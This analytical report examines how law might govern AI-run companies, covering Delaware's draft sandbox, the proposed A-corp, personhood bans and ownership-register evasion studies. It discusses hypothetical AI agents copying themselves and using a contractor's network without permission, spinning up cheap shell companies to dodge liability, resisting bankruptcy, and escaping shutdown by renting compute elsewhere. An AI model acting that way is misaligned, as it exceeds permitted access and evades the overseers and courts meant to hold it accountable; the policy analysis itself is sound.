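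The public certificate of formation must name the member, which Wyoming does not require for an LLC. But sandbox applicants must be Delaware entities, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person who wanted to test an AIC would first have to form something like an LLC, and the public would see the LLC's name. The application requires a human contact and the legal history of key personnel, but it does not expressly require applicants to disclose who ultimately owns them. This gap is odd because the proposal's main selling point is visibility. The committee could close it by adding a question to the form.

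The capital rules are the most demanding part of the draft. The Secretary of State would set a minimum amount, which the draft does not specify. The company would have to hold at least that much in cash or near-cash, and its assets would have to exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. It would also need enough capital for its line of business and the ability to pay its debts on time. With a minimum of $50,000, for example, a company that owed $200,000 would need more than $250,000 in assets, including at least $50,000 in cash or near-cash. It could not pay its owner anything that would take it below those levels.

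In return, the owner is not liable for the company's debts, unless they use the company for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or let it do business that they knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. But another clause obliges the owner to add capital whenever the company falls short, and lets creditors enforce that duty. If an AIC lost a lawsuit and owed $5 million that it didn't have, the capital clause, read literally, would make the owner cover the shortfall, while the liability clause would excuse them from paying. A court would probably narrow one of the clauses, but it is hard to predict which, and the choice would determine how much the victim recovers.

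The AI agent has to document every action it takes in a signed record. For the sandbox, records include everything the agent receives as input or creates as output, and the owner has to keep those relating to the test for at least two years after it ends. The draft also makes it easier to prove what an AI-run company knew and intended. It presumes that the agent intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that the company knows any fact the agent could derive from its training, which for a large language model is a great deal. These presumptions would help someone suing the company, but not a prosecutor trying to show what the founder intended, which was LoPucki's concern.

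Applicants have to swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent when the test ends or when officials order it. They also have to describe their emergency measures, and the committee has to be satisfied with the plan. The draft doesn't require anyone to demonstrate a shutdown before the company opens. That may be fine for an agent running on its owner's servers, but an agent that can rent computing power elsewhere is harder to stop, and a sworn statement is weak evidence that its owner could stop it.

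The sandbox's waivers are harder to assess. An applicant can ask for exemptions from Delaware statutes, regulations and licensing rules, although criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply and the agency responsible for a rule could refuse to waive it. Two members of the state's committee told Spotlight Delaware that they could not foresee which rules applicants would want waived. Its reporter asked the principal drafter, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, whether an AIC could run a small nuclear power plant. He conceded that it could but doubted that any company would. The definitions may limit the danger to the public more than the drafters intended, because an AIC can test its product only with a "counterparty", which has to be an entity. On a plain reading, it could not sell to individual consumers.

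### A strict limit that founders can avoid

The draft would restrict the formation of AI-run companies far more than existing law does, although its supporters present it as a way to welcome such companies. The table compares the draft with an ordinary Wyoming LLC, which an AI system can already run on a human owner's behalf.

| | Ordinary Wyoming LLC | Delaware's draft AIC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves it | The filing office | A majority of a committee with ten voting members |
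| Time | About one to five business days | 30 days, which the committee can extend to 60, or longer by agreement |
| Minimum capital | None | An amount to be set by the Secretary of State |
| Annual charge | $60 for most companies | $1,000 |
| Duration | Indefinite | Up to 24 months for each test |

An applicant would also have to submit a separate application, with a separate fee, for each product it wants to test. The committee's voting members would include the Attorney General and the Chief Justice of the Delaware Supreme Court, or their delegates, and a group like that is unlikely to process applications in bulk. If it approved ten a month for the sandbox's 30 months, it would create only 300 AICs. Late applicants would get less time, since only companies registered in the first six months could use the full two years before the sandbox closed. The act would expire 36 months after enactment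 unless legislators extended it.

If every AI-run company had to go through this process, there would be very few of them. But the draft does not forbid anyone from forming an ordinary LLC and letting an AI system run it. A founder who wanted a thousand companies could still form them in Wyoming by paying the state's fees, without going through Delaware's committee.

According to Zeberkiewicz, the main incentive to apply is the chance to test an autonomous company with a liability shield. Zeberkiewicz acknowledges that an ordinary LLC also has a shield, but the AIC's goes somewhat further. People can normally be liable for what their agents do, and the draft protects the owner of an adequately capitalised AIC from such claims. Applicants might also value a settled legal status and the possible exemptions. These benefits will appeal to established firms with lawyers and money to set aside,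 but much less to a founder who wants many cheap companies or wants to stay unknown.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a ban would fail because people would evade it, but people willing to evade a ban can just as easily decline to join a voluntary scheme. Legislators could still learn from the sandbox how a few hundred supervised AI-run companies behaved, what went wrong and whether the capital was enough to pay for it. That information would be useful, but because it would come from companies that volunteered for supervision, it might reveal little about the rest.

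### Objections in Delaware and Washington

Much of the criticism concerns who is behind the plan. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe it as a public-private partnership led by Norm Ai, Nay's company, which could gain business if AI agents need software to keep them within the law. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that the Department of State would not say whether the state was paying Norm Ai or what written agreements the two had.

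Patibanda-Sanchez is also in an awkward position. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would chair the committee, appoint two of its ten voting members, administer the sandbox and set the minimum capital. The same official is promoting the new form, and at a meeting in June called a new type of entity "really a huge benefit to our state's revenues", according to Spotlight Delaware. Company taxes and fees already supply more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. LoPucki predicted that this kind of income would discourage states from restricting AI-run companies. Delaware's draft is stricter than that prediction suggests, at least while the experiment lasts. The prediction would be better tested if the AIC moved out of the sandbox and into permanent law, as Patibanda-Sanchez hopes, because a permanent form would not earn the state much if companies still had to go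 through the committee.

The Chief Justice's seat raises a different conflict, because the Chief Justice could help admit a company and later hear a case about it. The draft sends disputes over an AIC's sandbox transactions to the Court of Chancery, whose decisions can be appealed to the Delaware Supreme Court.

Secrecy is the other main complaint. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, points out that the draft would exempt many records from the state's freedom-of-information law. The exemption covers whatever applicants and participants submit to the committee, whose members must keep those records confidential. A company that the committee rejects or expels cannot appeal to a court. The committee may publish interim reports but does not have to, and its final report is due only after the last test has ended. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez promise to pilot AI-run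 commerce "in daylight", but journalists, researchers and competitors would see little until the experiment was over. Officials would see a lot, and an AIC's business partners would learn that they were dealing with a temporary test entity and where to complain.

Several law professors object to the liability shield. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that there was no overall plan for dealing with the fallout from AI-governed companies. Andrew Baker of the University of California, Berkeley, considered the shield too generous and poorly justified, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Patibanda-Sanchez replies that the aim is to define where liability falls,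 not to shield anyone from it. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, thinks it would be irresponsible for Delaware, the leading state for company formation, to ignore the subject.

The critics are right that the owner's protection is the clearest legal change. They give less weight to the capital rules, which would leave victims better off than if they sued an LLC with no assets. How much better off depends on the minimum capital requirement, which nobody has set yet. A $5,000 minimum would barely matter, while a $1 million minimum would keep out almost everyone except large firms.

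The objections reached Congress on 26 October 2026, when James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer asking for documents about the proposal, including any safety assessments and details of industry involvement. According to TechSpot, Comer warned that the inquiry could lead to federal legislation restricting what states do with AI, and Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter. The inquiry may not outlast Comer's chairmanship. *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* (Sprunt, 2026) identifies the Democrat Robert Garcia as the committee's incoming chair, and Garcia's letters in November concerned investigations of President Trump's associates.

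As of 19 November 2026, nobody had introduced the bill, according to Quinn. Legislators could take it up when they return in January 2027. Because it imposes a tax, it needs votes from three-fifths of the members of each house.

### The A-corp

Some scholars want to go further and make registration compulsory. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) starts with the problem of identifying which AI system took an action. In its opening story, a user lets an AI agent improve a slow home internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults other companies' models and sends out several cheaper ones. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of these systems has used a defence contractor's network without permission. The cheaper models no longer exist, and the rest deny responsibility.

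Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity the law would need to establish. "Thin" identity connects an AI system's action to a human who can answer for it. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself, meaning a set of programs that lasts over time and pursues consistent goals. They think the law needs thick identity because owners cannot watch everything their agents do, so fines and damages have to influence the agents directly. A fine can't do that if it falls on the wrong agent.

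Their solution to both is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. Owners would have to disclose their identities, and a sale would take effect only once the new owner was on the public record. Owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could hold them personally liable in cases such as fraud or inadequate capital.

The company acts through cryptographic keys, in the following way:

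1. The human owner gives a master key to an AI manager.
2. The manager issues limited permissions to other AI systems. One copy might be able to read network settings, and another to spend up to $100.
3. A system that wants to make a deal signs it with its permission.
4. The other party checks the signature against a public registry, which takes a fraction of a second.
5. If the signature is valid, the deal binds the company, whichever program made it.

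In the story of the home network, investigators could trace the signature on the unlawful connection to the master key, the company and its owner without deciding whether seventeen copies of a model are one agent or seventeen. The technology is ordinary, since browsers already check websites' certificates in much the same way. Arbel and colleagues also consider the legal step modest, citing the DAO laws of Wyoming and Tennessee as precedents for replacing human management with secure software. Wyoming is a weaker precedent than they suggest, since its 2022 amendment put members back into management and required a human in control.

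Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle had no chance to check its credentials, AI agents might lie about who they are, and some customers prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would therefore eventually require AI agents to register before doing anything economically significant, and require businesses to check that they have. This avoids the main weakness of Delaware's draft, because an unregistered agent would struggle to find a bank or supplier willing to deal with it. It also amounts to a ban on unregistered AI agents, enforced through the people they do business with. Registering AI-run companies and banning them therefore differ less than Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez suggest.

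### Would AI systems sort themselves into firms?

The A-corp's approach to thin identity is straightforward, provided that the disclosed owners are real. Arbel and colleagues make a more ambitious claim about thick identity. They predict that AI systems will sort themselves into companies with consistent goals, without anyone having to inspect those goals.

The argument starts from the observation that an AI agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal, and that A-corps will hold both. A manager that gives broad powers to a system with different goals could lose everything, and no court would help, because the law recognises only what the key has signed. Suppose one copy of a model is trying to book its user a flight to Istanbul, and another is trying to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi prices but not buy plane tickets. Managers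 will make mistakes, but companies whose systems work against each other will waste their resources and run out of computing power, so the companies that survive will tend to be those with consistent goals.

This gives AI systems with different goals a reason not to share a company, but it doesn't give systems with the same goals a reason to stay in one. A single agent could run a hundred A-corps, and then no one could work out the number of agents by counting companies. Arbel and colleagues reply in a footnote that each new A-corp would involve registration and capital costs, and that splitting up would make a business harder to run. They point out that AT&T has not created millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers.

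The AT&T comparison is less reassuring for AI-run companies, which do not have to find a manager for each subsidiary. Even human owners split businesses when the protection from liability makes it worthwhile. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite, a New York taxi owner had divided a fleet among ten corporations with two cabs each. The court ruled that the facts the injured pedestrian had alleged were not enough to hold the owner personally liable.

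Companies that are cheap to form also weaken the threat of damages. An AI manager might consider a shortcut that would earn $5,000 but could cause $100,000 of harm, with an even chance of a successful lawsuit. If its company has $50,000 in assets, the expected loss is $25,000 and the shortcut isn't worth it. If the manager can use a new company that costs $100 to form and holds $1,000, the expected cost falls to $600, and the manager would take the shortcut even though its goals and the law are the same.

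Selection has a similar difficulty, because it removes bad companies only after they exist. Suppose founders create 1,000 well-organised A-corps a year, each lasting five years, and 60,000 badly organised ones, each lasting a month. There would be 5,000 of each at any time. The bad ones would keep failing, as the theory predicts, but new ones would keep replacing them. Some might not count as failures to the AI systems behind them, because a company that collects deposits, pays the money out and closes within a month has pursued a consistent goal.

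Reputation, however, gives AI systems a reason to keep a company rather than replace it. Arbel and colleagues expect lenders and business partners to prefer companies with a track record and enough capital to pay for mistakes. A company with five years of paid invoices is worth protecting even if a new one costs nothing, so AI systems that depend on credit or long contracts would probably keep the same companies. Reputation matters much less for small, one-off sales, and it doesn't protect people who never chose to deal with the company.

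Arbel and colleagues also want courts to be quick to hold owners liable when they create companies to escape responsibility. The ownership register would help by showing that one person owned all hundred companies. The pressure then falls on the human owner, and the law is again relying on thin identity. An owner can also remove the assets that are supposed to discipline the AI system. Arbel and colleagues concede in another footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI's might take everything out as dividends. An owner who did this every week would leave little for a court to seize or for the AI manager to protect.

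A minimum capital requirement would fix much of what is wrong with the theory. In the shortcut example, requiring $50,000 in every company would bring the expected loss back to about $25,000, however many companies the manager used. Keeping 5,000 short-lived companies open at once would tie up $250 million. Arbel and colleagues assume that new companies will have costs of this kind but do not propose an amount, and Delaware's draft leaves the figure to the Secretary of State. The requirement that humans own every A-corp would also slow the formation of companies, but only if owners had to approve each new company themselves. An owner could remove that check by giving an AI manager standing permission to form companies in their name.

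## The case for requiring an identified human behind every company

An AI manager with standing permission to form companies can create them as fast as a filing office accepts them, all in the same owner's name. A legislature could stop this by requiring an identified human to approve each new company and limiting how many companies one person may approve. The number of AI-run companies would then depend on how many people were willing to approve them. However, most people who want to keep humans in companies want them there to answer for the harm an AI system does, rather than to limit the number of companies.

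Terjesen and Ryall (2026), in *Why States Are Right To Reject AI Legal Personhood*, argue that the law can treat a corporation as a person only because there are people behind it. Courts can question its directors and executives, and can sometimes make its shareholders pay. Terjesen and Ryall warn that if AI systems were also legal persons, their users could build chains of AI-owned shell companies in which nobody was responsible. Shruti Rajagopalan offers historical support for this argument in a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Over two thousand years, Roman corporate bodies, Hindu idols, Islamic endowments and rivers have all acted in law through human officeholders whom the authorities could find, prosecute and replace. This describes past practice, however, and Bayern's ring of two LLCs would have no such officeholder.

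In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed a legal form with limited liability for what he called "non-human corporations". The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected, much as LoPucki had, that prison can deter a human executive but not an AI system. Milei answered that bankruptcy, confiscation and liquidation would deter any AI agent that valued its own survival (Buenos Aires Herald, *Milei, Harari clash over ‘non-human companies’ as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*). But Harari predicted that an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy would do anything to avoid it (quoted in The Irish Times, *Argentina’s AI chief executives are a scary thought*, 2026).

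Both men assume that an AI system loses something important when its company closes, which is doubtful if the system can open another for $100. In *The Personhood Predicament*, the lawyers Forrest and Caravello ask whether the public would be satisfied if a company shut down the AI agent responsible for some harm and started a new one in its place. Requiring a human for each company would at least make companies harder to replace.

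### Laws that deny AI systems personhood

*It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that legislators in twelve US states have introduced bills since 2022 to exclude AI systems from legal personhood. It counts four enacted bans, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. North Dakota's law is not really a ban. According to *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026), the original bill would have denied personhood to AI, animals and corporations, but legislators replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person" for interpreting the state's statutes.

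Idaho's two-sentence law of 2022 provides that environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects "shall not be granted personhood" (*Idaho Legislation*). It does not revoke the status of any company that Idaho recognised before July 2022. AI was a side issue at the time. Liebman describes the sponsor warning colleagues about orangutans with legal rights and a tree that owns itself.

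A 2024 Utah law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged the law as a breach of the separation of powers, and the case was pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). A Tennessee law of April 2026 excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person" throughout the state's code, according to a summary by the bill tracker FastDemocracy. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2, but that the bill stalled in the Senate.

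None of these laws stops an AI system from controlling a company while a human holds the title. They also don't stop one from controlling a company with no humans in it, because the company is the legal person and the AI system does not need to be one. AI Frontiers notes that the laws leave open whether non-persons can run corporations. Forrest, a former federal judge, describes a corporation that owns only an AI model and acts only through it, and doubts that the bans would prevent this. Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists AI chief executives among the reasons for the bill, but the Tennessee law that followed does not stop a company from having one.

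### Bills that would keep AI systems out of management

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AI systems from serving as an officer, director, manager "or similar role" in any legal entity, and would void any such appointment. The bill would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property. Whatever an AI system earned would belong to the person responsible for developing, deploying or operating it.

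The bill is still in the House Technology and Innovation Committee (Ohio House of Representatives, *House Bill 469*), and by June 2026 Caravello was calling it "seemingly dead". It belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so its sponsor would have to reintroduce it in 2027. Missouri legislators have proposed much the same rules, and a Senate committee heard one version in March (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). A Wisconsin bill also covered corporate office and property. AI Frontiers did not include either state's bill in its September count of enacted laws.

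Caravello thinks the Ohio bill would prevent a purely AI-run corporation, because a human would still have to be its officer or director. But it would do so only formally if the human director signed whatever a program recommended, since the program would hold no appointment to void. A court could decide that the program was serving in a "similar role", a phrase the bill does not define. The bill would be harder to apply to Bayern's operating agreement, which makes the company's acts depend on a program's output without giving the program any position. The bill's definition of a person also includes companies, so the "person responsible" for an AI system could be another LLC.

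The supervision clause would do more about actual control. Anyone who operates or has authority over an AI system would have to keep "proper oversight" of it if its output could affect people's welfare, property or public safety, and failing to do so could count as negligence. A director who signed documents without reading them might therefore lose a lawsuit. Another clause would let a victim seek damages from the people behind a shell company if they had deliberately left it too little money to pay. Both clauses are useful, but they apply only after someone has suffered harm and traced the owner. By then the company, and perhaps many copies of it, already exists.

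### Rules that require a human director

Some countries have required human directors since long before AI became a concern. The United Kingdom's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person. Delaware's corporation statute requires every board member to be a natural person, but if LoPucki is right that a corporation's certificate can dispense with the board, this requirement is only a default. US law generally has no such rule for LLCs.

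These rules determine who may be a director, but not how a director makes decisions. A British director who always follows a program's advice still counts as a human director. British law treats someone whose instructions a board habitually follows as a "shadow director", who owes many of a director's duties. But a shadow director has to be a person, so the category covers a human who gives orders through software but not the software itself. A director who never exercises independent judgement breaches a duty to the company, but someone has to complain about the breach, and the owners of an AI-run company may have wanted a director who defers to the program.

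Wyoming's DAO law applies a test based on who controls a company rather than who holds a title in it. Of the rules described so far, it is the only one under which a company could cease to exist because its human was a figurehead, though founders can avoid the law by forming an ordinary LLC.

### California's rule on autonomous harm

California has changed what defendants can argue in court without changing company law. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a 2025 statute prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the alleged harm autonomously. They can still dispute that the system caused the harm or that the harm was foreseeable, and they can argue that others share the blame.

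This rule applies to AI-run companies, whoever holds the title, because a company that acts through an AI system is using it. It would apply even to a company with no members. It is less clear whether the rule applies to the human behind the company. Owners and directors are not normally liable for a company's debts, so a victim would have to show that this particular person developed, modified or used the system. A nominee who had only lent a name could truthfully deny doing so. The victim might then win only against the company, which might have just $1,000 in its account.

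Requiring an identified human behind every company gives founders a reason to supervise their AI systems, but it doesn't limit how many companies they form. Federal law also doesn't require a human to review each contract. Baker McKenzie points out that since 2000 a contract has not been invalid merely because software made it without anyone's review, as long as the law can attribute the software's act to the person or company bound by the contract.

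### How a shortage of humans could slow new companies

A human requirement limits numbers only if each human counts towards a limited number of companies. The directorship rules fail this test, as LoPucki's two directors with more than 4,000 posts each demonstrate. The nearest thing in current law is the IRS rule that a responsible party can obtain only one tax number a day. The argument for a stricter rule runs as follows:

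1. **Copying software is almost free.** Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, observes that an AI system can turn into thousands or millions of near-identical copies overnight, while a corporation acts at the speed of the humans who direct it. LoPucki makes the same point about copying whole companies.
2. **Identified humans are scarce.** A person can refuse to sign, wants payment for taking a risk and can't be copied. LoPucki gives the need to find a manager as the reason human-run companies multiply slowly. Harari's statement in HITRECORD's *Should AI Have Legal Personhood?* likewise contrasts corporations, which have humans on their boards, with millions of unsupervised AI agents.
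3. **A rule can make humans the limiting input.** If H people are willing to stand behind AI-run companies, and each may stand behind at most k of them, no more than k × H such companies can lawfully exist.
4. **Slower founding leaves time to detect harm.** If a fraud takes 90 days to come to light, a founder forming 1,000 companies a day will have 90,000 of them by then. At ten a day, there will be 900.
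5. **Slower founding weakens selection for companies that merely multiply.** A company can no longer turn its surplus directly into copies, because each copy also needs a willing human.

The premises about copying and human speed come from Brakel, Harari and LoPucki. Brakel and Harari oppose personhood for AI, and LoPucki doubts that governments can stop software from controlling companies. None of them proposes limiting the number of companies by tying each one to a human. The conclusions about numbers, detection and selection also depend on further assumptions.

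The cap on companies per person, k, is one of those assumptions. With 50,000 willing people and a cap of five, there could be at most 250,000 AI-run companies. Without a cap, one willing person would be enough for any number of companies. Officials would have to either decide which companies count as AI-run or apply the cap to every company, which would be simpler but would affect far more people.

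The claim about detection assumes that harm grows with the number of companies. That is plausible for a scheme that opens a company, collects deposits and closes it before anyone complains. It is much less plausible for large companies, since one with a million customers could do as much damage as a thousand small ones but would count only once toward the cap.

The claim about selection holds best for very fast growth. If there are 1,000 AI-run companies, each needs its own human, and their number grows by 10% a year, they have to find 100 new people in the first year, which is easy. If their number doubles every week, they need 512,000 new people in the tenth week. The rule would prevent the growth that only software makes possible but barely affect growth at an ordinary business pace. It would also make selection favour the companies best at persuading or paying people to sign, and some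 companies would probably get good at this.

### Costs, privacy and people who only sign

The rule would be a small burden for someone founding a single company, who would only have to prove they are human. A cap on the number of companies per person would cause more trouble for people who use many companies for ordinary reasons. A landlord with forty buildings, each in its own LLC, would need three more people under a cap of ten. Legislators could exempt the subsidiaries of any parent company with an identified human behind it, which would help the landlord but would also let an AI manager form a thousand subsidiaries under one human.

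Holding the human personally responsible also has a drawback. Future of Citizenship's *Yuval Harari called for a global ban on AI legal personhood* gives the example of a condominium board president, who can have a new staircase installed without risking personal ruin if something goes wrong. Liability severe enough to deter paid signatories would also deter some volunteers like this. A narrower rule might punish only people who couldn't have overruled the AI system they signed for, but a court would then have to determine whether a signatory could have overruled it.

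The privacy objection depends on who sees the names. A cap doesn't require a public register, because only the officials who count each person's companies need to know who that person is. Japan and India already collect some owners' names for government use only. But in the United States, a cap wouldn't work if each state counted separately, since one person could reach the limit in Wyoming and start again in Delaware. Officials would need a way to recognise the same person in every state, which in practice means a shared database. That wouldn't satisfy people who object to any central record of ownership, and a leak would expose everyone in it.

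Critics of the personhood bans also complain that legislators are settling the question too early. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* warns that a ban could rule out ways of holding advanced AI agents responsible through their own assets. This complaint is weaker against a rule requiring an identified human behind every company, which involves no judgement about whether AI systems are conscious and would still let Delaware run its sandbox as an exception. Legislators could also give the requirement an expiry date. In The Regulatory Review, Tony Rost suggests a ten-year limit for Oklahoma's bill, after which legislators would have to vote on it again.

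A human who signs for a company without controlling it weakens the accountability argument more than the argument about numbers. That person doesn't restrain the company, but it still counts toward the cap on how many companies the signer may stand behind. How much this slows anyone down depends on the price of a signature and on how often registers and identity checks catch nominees. If people will sign for $50 and each may stand behind only one company, the signatures for a million companies would cost $50 million. A rich founder could afford that, unless the risk of punishment for signing were real enough to push the price much higher.

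## Do ownership registers and identity checks reveal who controls a company?

To enforce a cap on the number of companies per person, officials would have to tell owners from nominees, or at least recognise when the same nominee appears more than once. Governments' two main tools for this are beneficial-ownership registers, which record the people behind each company, and identity checks, which confirm that a person in the record exists. An AI system can control a company that meets both requirements if a real person signs for it. A false entry may also last for years if nobody checks it after filing.

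### What a company has to report

Most registers follow the rules of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body set up to fight money laundering. These rules require governments to make sure that the authorities can find out who owns and controls a company. The FATF defines a beneficial owner as a natural person, so an AI system with the final say over a company cannot be its beneficial owner. If no human controls the system, the company has no beneficial owner.

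The FATF tells banks how to search for the owner of a corporate customer, and many registers use similar steps:

1. Find anyone who holds a controlling share of the company, directly or through other companies. The usual threshold is 25%.
2. If nobody holds that much, or the holders don't seem to be in charge, find anyone who controls the company by other means.
3. If that fails too, record the person who holds the post of senior manager.

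Companies House, the United Kingdom's company registry, defines a "person with significant control" as someone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove directors, or otherwise influences key decisions (*Understanding identity verification for people with significant control (PSCs)*, 2026). A relative who has retired from a family firm but still approves its big decisions could count. A company that finds no such person can say so on the register and doesn't have to name a manager instead.

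People can stay off the record by keeping their stakes below the 25% threshold. If five people own 20% each, none of them reaches it. Someone who owns 60% of a holding company that owns 40% of a business has an indirect share of 24% if officials multiply the two figures, though some countries, including the UK, would credit a majority owner with the holding company's whole 40%. Where no owner qualifies, the fallback is to name a manager, who may own nothing. A company that nobody owns gets the same kind of entry.

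### A chain of four companies

Suppose company A sells phone cases online. B owns A, and C owns B. C and D own each other, as in the rings that Bayern and LoPucki describe, and one AI system runs all four. The table compares an honest filing with one in which the founder breaks the ring by paying a student to sign as D's owner.

| Company | Direct owner | Beneficial owner in an honest filing | Beneficial owner if the student signs |
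| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | B | None, or a senior manager's name | The student, 100% |
| B | C | None, or a senior manager's name | The student, 100% |
| C | D | None, or a senior manager's name | The student, 100% |
| D | C (the student in the second version) | None, or a senior manager's name | The student, 100% |

If the companies report their owners honestly, an official who traces A's ownership goes to B, C and D, and then back to C. If all four companies are on one register, a simple program can detect this loop by flagging any company it reaches twice. Moody's, which sells company data, lists circular ownership among seven warning signs of a suspicious shell company. But if C is in a country that doesn't collect owners' names, the official finds a foreign parent and can't trace the ownership any further.

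If the founder pays the student to be listed as the owner, all four companies lead to one real adult who owns everything, as in the entry for an ordinary small business. A search for missing or circular owners would then miss this founder, though it would flag one who reported the ownership honestly.

Governments can require nominees to disclose whom they act for. In 2018, eight G20 countries, including the United States, still let people act as nominee shareholders without doing so, according to Transparency International's *G20 Leaders or Laggards* (2018). The FATF tightened its rules on nominees in 2022. But even an honest nominee may have no human to disclose if the instructions come from a program whose founder has left.

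If the founder can still overrule the software, the founder controls the company, and an accurate ownership register would list the founder. The police or a victim's lawyer would then know whom to contact. The register would not show that an AI system makes the everyday decisions, because it lists only people. It therefore could not be used to count AI-run companies unless companies also had to report who, or what, manages them.

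### Whether formation agents check their customers

Founders who hire a formation agent may never deal with the registry, so the agent is often the first person who could ask for a passport. In the late 2000s, the political scientist Jason Sharman tested whether agents do this by emailing 54 of them in 22 countries, posing as a consultant who wanted confidentiality and low taxes. Of the 45 that replied, 17 offered to form a company without proof of identity. Thirteen of those 17 were in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies. Only 4 of the 28 agents in places often called tax havens made such an offer. Sharman recounts in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016) that one firm in Wyoming also suggested paying to use an employee's Social Security number. The IRS asks a company's responsible party for such a number.

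*Global Shell Games* reports a later, much larger test in which Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 agents in 182 countries. (A later book by Findley and colleagues gives slightly lower totals of 7,456 emails, 3,771 agents and 181 countries.) The team invented 21 consultants and chose at random which kind of email each agent received. In the baseline email, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. Other customers worked in government procurement in countries known for corruption, worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia, or offered extra money for confidentiality. Some emails reminded the agent of the FATF's rules.

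Two people coded each reply separately. They counted an agent as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partially compliant if it asked for weaker evidence, such as an ordinary scan. By this standard, agents did not ask for proper identification in 48% of replies, and did not ask for any in 22%.

Both percentages are shares of the replies, not of the agents approached. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that of 7,146 approaches, 4,365 got no answer, 747 got a refusal and 616 got an offer of a company without any identification. The 616 offers are 22% of the replies but less than 9% of the approaches.

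The lower percentage shows how many emails a customer's search takes, which was about 12 in the international sample and 11 in the American one. The higher percentage is a better measure of how agents behave when they answer. Silence could have been a polite way of avoiding a suspicious customer, so the researchers later sent the silent firms a harmless email asking whether they were still in business. The vast majority didn't answer that either.

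In the US sample, 41.5% of the incorporation agents that replied required no documents, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Only 10 of 1,722 asked for notarised documents, and agents in Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the most willing to sell an untraceable company. One likely reason is that the United States, like many other countries, did not regulate these agents.

The FATF expects agents to be more careful with riskier customers. The next table gives the results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent and omits refusals and partial compliance.

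| Customer | Agent asked for certified ID | Agent asked for no ID | No reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low-risk consultant | 18.9% | 8.7% | 44.9% |
| Procurement consultant from a country known for corruption | 15.2% | 8.9% | 53.6% |
| Consultant to Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia | 15.3% | 5.4% | 58.1% |
| Consultant offering extra payment | 14.2% | 6.0% | 49.9% |

Risky customers got fewer replies, but the agents who did reply were no more likely to ask for certified documents. Offering extra money reduced requests for certified ID, as the researchers stress, but agents also made fewer offers to provide a company without any ID, so paying more did not clearly make an anonymous company easier to buy.

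The team repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10% of approaches, full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, and refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into these changes, because the second search for agents was more thorough and the industry had changed. But the figures did not clearly improve, although many governments had tightened their ownership rules between the two rounds.

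Better laws on paper may still help a little. Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, compared the FATF's ratings of countries with what 1,639 agents did when asked for a confidential company. The rating for the rule on beneficial ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in agents' behaviour, and the ratings for two related rules explained almost none. The 2022 paper used a broader index of each country's financial-secrecy laws, which explained about 17% of the variation.

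A few places did much better. Jersey licenses its formation agents and has long kept owners' names at its registry. Jersey Finance's *Solving the beneficial ownership conundrum* reports that the experiment recorded no breach there. Jersey Finance promotes the island's financial industry, so it has an interest in reporting this, but the researchers also found near-perfect compliance in several countries that regulate their agents. This suggests that the problem is enforcement, and that a government willing to inspect agents can largely solve it within its own borders.

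These experiments measured offers to form companies, not finished companies, and some formation agents might have asked for a passport before taking payment. Even so, the results are a bigger problem for a limit on AI-run companies than for ordinary policing. Writing to a dozen formation agents is a nuisance for a person, but an AI system could do it in minutes. It would also need only one willing agent, since it could use the same one for the next thousand companies.

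### Checking that the named person is real

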